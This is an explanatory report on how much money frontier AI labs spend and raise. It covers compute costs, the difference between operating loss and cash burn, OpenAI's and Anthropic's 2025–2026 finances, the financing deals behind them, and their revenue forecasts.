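# How much money frontier AI labs need, and how access to capital shapes competition

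## What a frontier lab spends money on, and what "$20 billion to $30 billion a year" can mean

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power and finances, covers five in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which Elon Musk merged into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, while the other three belong to larger companies.

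A frontier lab's biggest expense is compute, the processing capacity that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. Very few companies can fund spending on that scale. Whether access to that much money is what keeps a lab at the frontier is harder to answer, and depends first on what the money pays for.

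### Where the money goes

Labs spend a lot of their money on trial and error. Researchers think of a change to a model's design or training data, write code to test it, and then need chips to run the test. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats people and chips as complements, because a team needs ideas to test and enough chips to find out which ones are good. The paper borrows an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that equation, a lab that doubles its research labour but not its chips makes about 1.46 times the progress, while a lab that doubles both makes twice the progress. The exponents are a modelling choice and aren't reliable to the second decimal, but the form of the equation explains why labs bid for researchers and chips at the same time.

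After running experiments to choose a training recipe, the lab uses it at full scale in a final training run, which produces the model it names and releases. The lab then runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Inference costs grow with use, so a lab with a popular product pays more every month, and answers to people on free plans use chip time too.

Labs spend heavily on staff, but they spend more on compute. Epoch AI sorted the spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research and development (R&D) compute, other compute, staff and everything else, counting pay in shares as a cost. Compute made up 57% to 70% of each company's total. The Anthropic figures are based on the company's projections for 2025, obtained by the news site The Information, which don't list staff costs separately.

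Labs also pay for chips and buildings in different ways, which makes their spending hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it is a running cost for them. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips, which they pay for up front and share between their frontier labs, their advertising systems and, in Google's case, outside customers. Nobody outside those two companies knows exactly what share the labs get, which is why Epoch AI's estimates for them have such wide error bars.

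### Why the price of one training run misleads

People who ask what a frontier model costs often mean the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that this cost had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Many large companies could afford a run of that size.

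It is also a small part of what a lab spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on R&D compute. To price a run they used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated peak that a chip achieves in practice, which they took to be 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Their standard chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations on it needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across the full ranges of both assumptions, the same run costs anywhere from $12 million to $56 million, and all outside estimates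 of training costs are about this uncertain.

Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, while the two Chinese companies, which disclosed their figures when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent $216 million and $141 million over comparable periods. Final runs were therefore a minority of spending at companies of very different sizes. The MiniMax figure is less certain than the others because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost, and without that model's family the share drops to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

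Still, a company that budgets only for the final training run covers perhaps a tenth to a quarter of its development compute and none of its inference. The rest of the development compute went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, unreleased models, and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for the final run. A lab's total compute spending can also rise when its final run uses less compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. More efficient algorithms lower the cost of a given result, but frontier labs are trying to get better results.

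Labs rarely disclose how they divide their compute. The most recent estimate that separates experiments, final runs and inference is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, put inference at $1.8 billion. Adding the $5 billion for R&D, which includes about $500 million for final runs, gives a split of roughly two-thirds for experiments and other research, 7% for final runs and a little over a quarter for inference. The available figures for 2025 show only that R&D and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute. In September 2026, Anthropic released figures for its R&D compute alone, covering a single week in July. About 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research that AI systems drove themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

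### One lab, several bills

Accountants, lenders and journalists count a lab's spending differently, so the same purchases can produce different totals. The differences are easiest to see with a hypothetical lab.

Suppose this lab takes in $10 billion from customers in a year. It pays $4 billion for inference and $14 billion for research and staff, and it gives employees shares worth another $2 billion. It also buys $5 billion of chips, which it expects to use for five years. The chip purchase is capital expenditure, or capex, which is cash spent on long-lived assets that a company charges against profit over several years. The chips therefore add only $1 billion to this year's costs, though the lab has already spent the full $5 billion in cash. The shares count as a cost but use no cash.

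| $ billion | Counted as a cost | Paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 4 | 4 |
| Research and staff | 14 | 14 |
| Pay in shares | 2 | 0 |
| Chips | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 23 |
| Revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 11 (operating loss) | 13 (cash burn) |

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of securities. Cash burn is the amount by which cash paid out for operations and capex exceeds cash received from customers. "Spending" has no fixed meaning, so a reporter could fairly use it for either the $21 billion or the $23 billion.

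Burn can also be smaller than the operating loss. If the lab buys no chips the following year and nothing else changes, it still records $1 billion of depreciation on the old ones, so the operating loss stays at $11 billion while burn falls to $8 billion. Burn is the better guide to how much outside money a lab must find.

The operating loss is also uncertain, because it depends on the lab's guess that the chips will stay useful for five years. At three years, the annual charge would be $1.7 billion and the loss $11.7 billion, though the cash spent would be the same. Investors dispute similar guesses at much larger companies. Axios' *Elon Musk, Big Tech get creative as they burn through AI money*, from February 2026, reports that Michael Burry, a sceptic known for betting against the American housing market, calculated that Oracle was overstating its future earnings by nearly 27% and Meta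 by nearly 21%. Morgan Stanley's analysts were milder, saying that the big technology companies disclose too little for outsiders to be sure of the cost.

Finally, the invented lab may have signed contracts for $100 billion of computing capacity in future years. This compute commitment is not in the table because the lab has neither received the capacity nor paid for it. Spread over five years, it comes to $20 billion a year, twice what the lab's customers now pay it. The risk depends on the contract's terms. If the lab cannot cancel, it must pay even for chips it does not use. Other commitments can be cancelled. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from July 2026, describes an agreement, which either company can cancel, for Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

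Figures in real accounts diverge even more than those in the invented ones. Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned stock listing on October 26, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.3 billion and compute cost $8.9 billion. The operating loss was $693 million, but the net loss was $80.7 billion. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, the amount it owed those investors grew, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as an expense. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. Someone citing this prospectus could therefore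 report that Anthropic lost $81 billion, lost $0.7 billion or took in $3.9 billion.

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments also vary. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centres that Anthropic will set up with partners. Adding these to the total gives about $800 billion, so the two estimates probably differ only in what they include. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that an amended filing a week later raised the figure to more than $895 billion.

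### Is $20 billion to $30 billion a year right?

The claim that a frontier lab spends $20 billion to $30 billion a year has no clear original source and no definition of "spends", so it is hard to call right or wrong. The invented lab's costs and cash outlay fall within that range, but its operating loss and cash burn are well below it.

OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and $34 billion in total. The first figure is below the $20 billion to $30 billion range, and the second is above it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute alone would cost $50 billion in 2026.

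Anthropic passed through the range at speed. Its compute bill was about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. Multiply each by four and the annual pace goes from $13 billion to $22 billion to almost $40 billion. On that measure the range described Anthropic for about one quarter. A different line of the accounts gives another answer again: R&D World reports that Anthropic's research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Pfizer spent, and a pace just under $20 billion a year. (Much research spending is itself compute, so the two lines overlap and nobody should add them together.)

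People could easily confuse this figure with the cost of building a frontier training system for 2026, which *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) put at $35 billion to $45 billion. Such a system lasts for years, and a lab can rent one by the month from whoever raised the money to build it.

The range is best read as an order of magnitude. It was slightly below OpenAI's total costs in 2025 and about right for Anthropic's compute spending in the spring of 2026. It is too low for either company's gross spending at the end of 2026, however measured. It may be much too high as an estimate of the outside cash a lab needs each year, as Anthropic's first half shows.

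### Where the money comes from

A lab can get money from customers, share sales, borrowing, a parent or sister company, and its suppliers. Most labs combine several of these.

Customers have become a far larger source of money than they were a year ago. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion a year between the start of 2026 and late August. These figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. The companies had not yet collected that much, and they could lose customers.

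A lab that sells shares gives up part of the company but never has to repay the money. Borrowing doesn't reduce the owners' stakes, but interest is due whether or not the next model succeeds. Lenders also prefer borrowers with a long record of steady cash flow, which frontier labs lack, so some of the borrowing is done by the companies that build data centres for them. Oracle was issuing both debt and shares to fund this construction in early 2026.

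A parent company with large profits can pay a lab's costs, as Google and Meta do. A sister company, meaning one with the same controlling owner as the lab, can play a similar role. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told Axios that xAI merged with SpaceX because xAI needed capital to compete with Google and Meta.

Suppliers have a reason to help fund labs, since a lab with more money buys more chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing capacity to Anthropic and have invested in it. They also buy its models and compete with it. When a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, this is called circular financing. Suppliers can also help without handing over cash, by promising to pay if the lab does not.

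That kind of promise often works through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to borrow money and buy assets that it leases to the lab. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU chips for five years. That commitment allowed a company called AI XPV Platform to arrange $34.5 billion in loans from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. The company uses the loans to buy racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that benefits as more TPU systems go into service, can take over the lease or arrange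 a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Anthropic can thus use about $35 billion of machines without first raising that money. The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. The largest portion of the debt it guarantees, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion it does not guarantee pays 8.5%. The lenders without a guarantee are also repaid last, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the guarantee's value.

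Epoch AI concludes from this and related deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That may be true, at least for Anthropic. But lenders accepted only 13% of this debt without backing from a richer company, and a lab that Broadcom or Google did not want to support would find it much harder to borrow.

### How fast the sums have grown

Labs' total fundraising has grown about as fast as their costs. By September 2025, OpenAI had raised a total of about $62 billion, Anthropic about $30 billion and xAI about $22 billion. Some of that money had been promised but not yet paid. Those totals were multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, roughly double all its earlier fundraising. By October 2026, Anthropic's total had reached $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

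Compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, by You's estimate. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that global capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year. It argued that the labs could keep growing this fast only if they took a larger share of the world's chips, or if AI sped up the economy enough to pay for more of them.

The total a lab has raised is also a poor guide to how much it has spent. Of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised, it still had $131 billion on hand in October. According to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic expects to incur roughly $448 billion in commitments before the end of 2030, and its cash on hand would cover less than a third of that.

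## OpenAI: a lab that depends on outside investors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026. Investors supplied most of it, because sales do not yet cover the company's costs. OpenAI expects to take in about $35 billion in revenue in 2026 and spend $45 billion more than that, so customers will pay for less than half of its spending this year.

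OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish accounts. It has announced only a few financial figures. Reporters have pieced together others from documents that OpenAI gave to shareholders and business partners, and from anonymous sources who know the numbers.

### 2025: $34 billion of costs and $8 billion of burn

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. Revenue beat OpenAI's internal target of $10 billion. Research and development cost about $19 billion, and sales and marketing cost close to $6 billion. The remaining $9 billion, roughly, went to running the models and everything else.

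OpenAI burned only $8 billion in cash that same year, according to reporting by The Information that the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarises in *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). If OpenAI collected about $13 billion from customers and burned $8 billion, it paid out some $21 billion in cash. The other $13 billion of its costs was not paid in cash that year.

### The first quarter of 2026, line by line

The gap between costs and cash is easier to examine for the first quarter of 2026, because The Information reported on June 16 on documents that OpenAI had given its shareholders. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, goes through the figures. The rows marked "by subtraction" are calculated from the other rows.

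| First quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue, mainly inference | −3.5 |
| Gross profit | 2.2 |
| Research and development | −8.6 |
| Other operating costs (by subtraction) | −2.9 |
| Operating loss | −9.3 |
| Pay in shares, which uses no cash | +2.3 |
| Other gaps between loss and cash (by subtraction) | +3.3 |
| Cash burn | −3.7 |

OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled from a year earlier. After paying to serve its customers, the company kept 39% of that revenue as gross profit, up from 33%. It spent almost four times that gross profit on research and development.

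With no research costs, OpenAI would still have lost about $0.7 billion in the quarter. That is close to breaking even, but short of the profit that people sometimes argue the labs would make if they stopped developing new models. OpenAI would also have been selling models that competitors were about to overtake, so probably no one at the company would want to do this.

OpenAI's cash burn was $5.6 billion smaller than its operating loss. Pay in shares, which uses no cash, explains more than $2.3 billion of the difference. Existing shareholders bear the cost of that pay, since each now owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

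The remaining $3.3 billion or so must be a mixture of timing differences and other costs that used no cash. A company can use a data centre in March and pay for it in April. It can collect a year's subscription in January but count only a quarter of it as revenue by the end of March. It also records depreciation on equipment it paid for in earlier years.

Some of these gaps between losses and cash burn close later, when OpenAI pays its suppliers, though expenses paid in shares never require cash. The company burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter and now expects to burn $45 billion over the whole year. That leaves about $41 billion for the other nine months, almost four times the first quarter's pace. Its operating loss grew by only 45% between the first quarter and the third, so bigger losses alone can't explain the increase. Late bills, advance payments for capacity, or hardware purchases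 probably account for much of it.

The same documents also show a net loss of more than $21.3 billion, but about $12.4 billion of that is an accounting charge similar to the one in Anthropic's accounts. The charge relates to warrants and convertible interests, which are rights to obtain shares, that OpenAI issued when it sold equity and set up the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. This charge has almost no bearing on how much money OpenAI needs.

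### Losses through September

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the third-quarter figure to a person familiar with the matter. The loss figures come from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

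The Journal's figures are for an "adjusted" operating loss, which leaves out pay in shares. People familiar with the results put that pay at $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to a Journal report cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it to the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives $13.5 billion, the figure the Financial Times later reported. Comparing the first quarter's $9.3 billion with the third quarter's $10.9 billion therefore mixes two different measures and makes the losses seem to have grown much less than they did.

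| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss with pay in shares | Adjusted loss per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | about 7.0 | 9.3 | $1.23 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | – | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | 13.5 | $1.09 |

Between the first quarter and the third, OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by $4.3 billion and its quarterly costs rose by $8.5 billion. Most of the resulting increase in its loss came in the second quarter. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $3.3 billion while the adjusted loss rose by only $0.8 billion.

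OpenAI lost more than twenty times as much as Anthropic in the third quarter, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Anthropic had first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter. Part of the revenue gap could come from accounting, since Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. That difference doesn't explain the gap in losses.

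### How the forecasts moved

OpenAI forecast in February that it would burn about $25 billion in 2026. On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the forecast had risen by 80%, citing people familiar with the company's finances. The table lists the main forecasts by the date OpenAI made them or reporters published them.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Where the figure comes from |
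|---|---|---|
| February | Burn of $25 billion in 2026 | OpenAI forecast, by way of The Information |
| February | About $600 billion for compute by 2030 | OpenAI, speaking to investors |
| May | Burn of about $305 billion, 2026 to 2030 | OpenAI projection in press reports |
| June | Burn of $57 billion in 2027 | OpenAI forecast, by way of The Information |
| July | Burn of $278 billion, 2026 to 2030; $856 billion for compute and infrastructure | Presentation for a computing deal, by way of the Financial Times |
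| December | Burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 | People familiar with the finances |

OpenAI now expects to burn cash sooner, but not much more of it across 2026 and 2027. It raised its forecast for 2026 by $20 billion, which made headlines in December, but lowered its forecast for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion. The total for the two years rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion.

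By December OpenAI had already spent most of the extra money for 2026, but the saving forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion.

OpenAI expects to burn more cash in 2026 than it first planned because its planned spending has grown faster than its revenue forecast. It now expects about $35 billion in revenue, some 16% more than it forecast early in the year, though slightly less than the $36 billion in its July presentation. Planned spending for 2026, measured roughly as revenue plus burn, rose from about $55 billion to $80 billion within ten months. 金融界 lists contracts for computing capacity as a main cause, along with a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device OpenAI is developing.

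### A larger compute plan and a smaller burn

OpenAI's longer-term forecasts seem to contradict each other. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, which it presented as scaling back its plans. Five months later it showed a prospective partner a figure of $856 billion, 43% more. Yet its projected cash burn over five years fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion.

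The main explanation, given by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, is that partners finance much of the construction. Suppose a data-centre company borrows $50 billion to build a site for OpenAI, which agrees to rent it for $10 billion a year from 2030. A plan for "compute and infrastructure" might include the whole $50 billion. OpenAI's burn through 2030 would include only one year's rent, because the other payments fall due after the forecast ends.

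Revenue is the other half of the explanation. Burn is spending minus revenue, so OpenAI can plan for more compute and less burn if it also expects to sell more. The July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. Combined with the latest forecasts of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, and assuming a steady growth rate from 2027 to 2030, that implies total revenue of roughly $880 billion over the five years. Adding $278 billion of outside money would give OpenAI about $1.16 trillion to spend, and $856 billion of compute would take up around three-quarters of it. On these projections, OpenAI could afford the plan even if it had to pay for all of the compute itself.

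OpenAI's plan works only if its revenue grows tenfold in four years. If revenue reached $175 billion in 2030, half of what OpenAI projects, the five-year revenue total would be nearly $300 billion lower. Unless OpenAI could cut its spending to match, it would need about twice as much outside money as it now expects.

The two forecasts are hard to compare directly. The lower compute figure dates from February and the higher burn figure from May, when OpenAI may already have been planning for more compute. Stan also points out that the February target was for compute alone, while the July figure covered infrastructure too. Early in the year, OpenAI also gave investors a forecast of about $750 billion through 2030. The shareholder documents put its commitments to cloud companies at an estimated $665 billion as of the end of 2025, mostly off its balance sheet. OpenAI couldn't sensibly have a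 target of $600 billion for the same spending to which it had already committed $665 billion, so these figures must cover different things.

龙 treats the $665 billion as money OpenAI must pay even if demand for AI grows less than expected. This concern is right, but how much OpenAI could renegotiate would depend on each contract. Suppliers sometimes accept a smaller or later payment when the alternative is a customer that cannot pay.

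The five-year projection also suggests that the lower burn for 2027 is temporary. If OpenAI burns a combined $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 and the July total still holds, it would burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. Investors who put money in now should expect OpenAI to seek more funding later.

### From $122 billion to $20 billion

OpenAI raised money easily at the start of 2026. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), a company announcement of February 27, listed investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip company Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, bringing OpenAI's value to $852 billion with the new money included. The investors in the round together received about 14% of the company.

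Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to AI labs, promised $80 billion of OpenAI's record $122 billion March round. After SoftBank's share, about $12 billion was left for the more than two dozen other investors. The round is therefore not evidence that ordinary investors had $122 billion to spare for OpenAI.

The money also didn't all arrive at once. OpenAI's cash and securities rose from $40 billion to a little over $73 billion during the first quarter while it burned $3.7 billion, so investors must have paid in roughly $37 billion. If the other $85 billion had arrived by the end of September, OpenAI should have had at least $117 billion by then, even if it had already burned all the cash it would burn that year. The reported figure, "more than $100 billion", could be a loose description of a larger sum, but more likely some investors still owe part of what they promised.

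In June OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing but might be in no hurry to go through with it. By mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a listing in 2026, and the company was in early talks about another private funding round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. The listing is now due in the first half of 2027.

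The private round has gone badly. Six people who knew about the fundraising told the Financial Times that in September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. On October 30 the newspaper reported a lower target of about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). OpenAI had secured an initial $11 billion by November 10. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces a social-media post that attributes a higher figure to CNBC, but on December 1 the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion. By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a financial adviser's account of finding no interest among wealthy clients and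 of "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

At a burn rate of $45 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a month, OpenAI's $20 billion round would last a little over five months. The $11 billion it has secured would last just under three. At the faster pace of April to December, about $4.6 billion a month, the full $20 billion would last less than four and a half months.

OpenAI's existing cash matters far more to it than this round. More than $100 billion would last over two years at the 2026 burn rate. If OpenAI burns about $14 billion in the last quarter of 2026, receives the $11 billion, and then burns $40 billion in 2027 as planned, it would begin 2028 with about $57 billion. At $64 billion a year, that would run out towards the end of 2028, or later if any money is still owed from the March round. OpenAI can therefore keep operating for a good while without filling this round, but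 it can't carry out its compute plan if it raises no money for two years.

Borrowing is the obvious alternative, and OpenAI plans to do it. But OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The extra interest would be bearable, since one extra percentage point on $50 billion of debt costs $500 million a year, about 1% of OpenAI's current burn. Finding enough lenders would be a bigger problem, because many pension funds and insurers have rules against holding much unrated debt.

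### What investors doubt and what OpenAI answers

Investors have complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI's finances are opaque and that it is burning cash too fast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, adds a specific grievance about annualised revenue, or run rate. OpenAI told investors that the figure for September was about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had led them to expect a month earlier.

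Even the corrected figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's forecast for the rest of the year. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and had $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, which leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth. That is an annual pace of about $50 billion, which OpenAI said it had already reached in September. Either growth is about to stop for three months, or the forecast is cautious, or the September figure made the business look better than it was. A cautious forecast would be good news for investors and a flattering September figure would not, but they can't tell which explanation is right without better accounts than OpenAI gives them.

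Investors can also buy Anthropic's shares instead, now that they trade publicly. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Not all of this is OpenAI's fault. AI stocks fell in the autumn, partly because investors feared new regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and Anthropic listed for less than people first expected.

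OpenAI says its growth is speeding up. It told the Financial Times that annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that annualised revenue from businesses doubled. It has 1.2 billion weekly users and almost 100 million paying subscribers. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in early November that businesses now provide more than half of revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the growth to new models, steep price cuts and more focus on AI agents, and notes that Anthropic's growth was slowing at the same time.

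Those facts can support either side. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week without paying, and each of their questions costs OpenAI money. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced in February, may recover some of that cost. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August the company said advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year at the current pace, which is still tiny compared with $45 billion of burn. Price cuts win customers but leave less from each sale to pay for research. However, OpenAI's adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in a single quarter when it was cutting prices, and that is the best evidence the company has.

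OpenAI's case depends mostly on the forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027. To meet it, quarterly revenue would have to grow about 32% every quarter, from $12.6 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to nearly $38 billion in the last quarter of 2027. OpenAI's average growth for 2026 is about 30% a quarter, if fourth-quarter revenue is as expected. The company would therefore have to grow slightly faster than it has this year, from a base more than twice as large. That is possible, since Anthropic grew even faster in the middle of 2026 from a similar size.

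If growth slowed to 20% a quarter, revenue in 2027 would be about $81 billion, which is $24 billion short. The extra cash burn would depend on how quickly OpenAI could cut costs. If it avoided the full cost of serving the customers it failed to gain, burn would rise by about $9 billion at the first quarter's margin. If it had already committed to pay for the capacity, burn could rise by the whole $24 billion, to $64 billion.

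OpenAI would probably still find the money, though on worse terms. According to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new cash, so a $20 billion investment buys less than 2% of the company. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list for less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves. Even at $800 billion, it could raise $45 billion, a full year's cash burn, by selling about 5% of the company, if enough people wanted to buy the shares.

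## Anthropic: paying for computing from sales, suppliers and a stock listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and took in $17 billion from customers. Unlike OpenAI, it can pay for its compute from sales, though it has promised suppliers far more for later years than it earns today.

Anthropic's finances are also easier to check. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and shareholders can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, added unaudited third-quarter results on November 2, and updated the document again on November 10.

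### More cash coming in than going out

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash, and it spent $482 million on capex, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That left about $3.45 billion, so Anthropic needed no outside money to pay its bills in those six months.

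Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million. Excluding costs that use no cash, mainly pay in shares, it had an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion. The other $2.3 billion of operating cash probably came from interest and from timing differences like those in OpenAI's accounts, which provide a new benefit every quarter only while a company is growing.

Most of the net loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, so it has little to do with any of this. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company then worth $100 billion, and can swap the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion. The company must then record an $8 billion expense, although it has paid no cash. If the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the company still pays no cash. The other shareholders bear the cost, as they do when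 a company pays employees in shares.

Because Anthropic's value kept rising, the charge grew by another $21.9 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The net loss for the year had reached $104 billion by the end of September, including $94 billion from revaluation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

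Anthropic has some ordinary debt. Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts it at $6.2 billion and suggests that an unprofitable company could struggle to pay the interest. But Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes older, interest-free loans from Amazon that also total $6.2 billion. These are probably the same loans, and if so, Anthropic owes no interest on them.

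### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic measures its progress with a ratio it calls compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = revenue ÷ cost of compute and infrastructure

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, about 2.1 times its compute cost of $5.6 billion. That cost includes compute for both research and answering customers. Staff, marketing and all other costs came to about $5 billion, so Anthropic needed revenue of about 1.9 times its compute cost to break even.

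The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Compute cost | Compute efficiency | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 |

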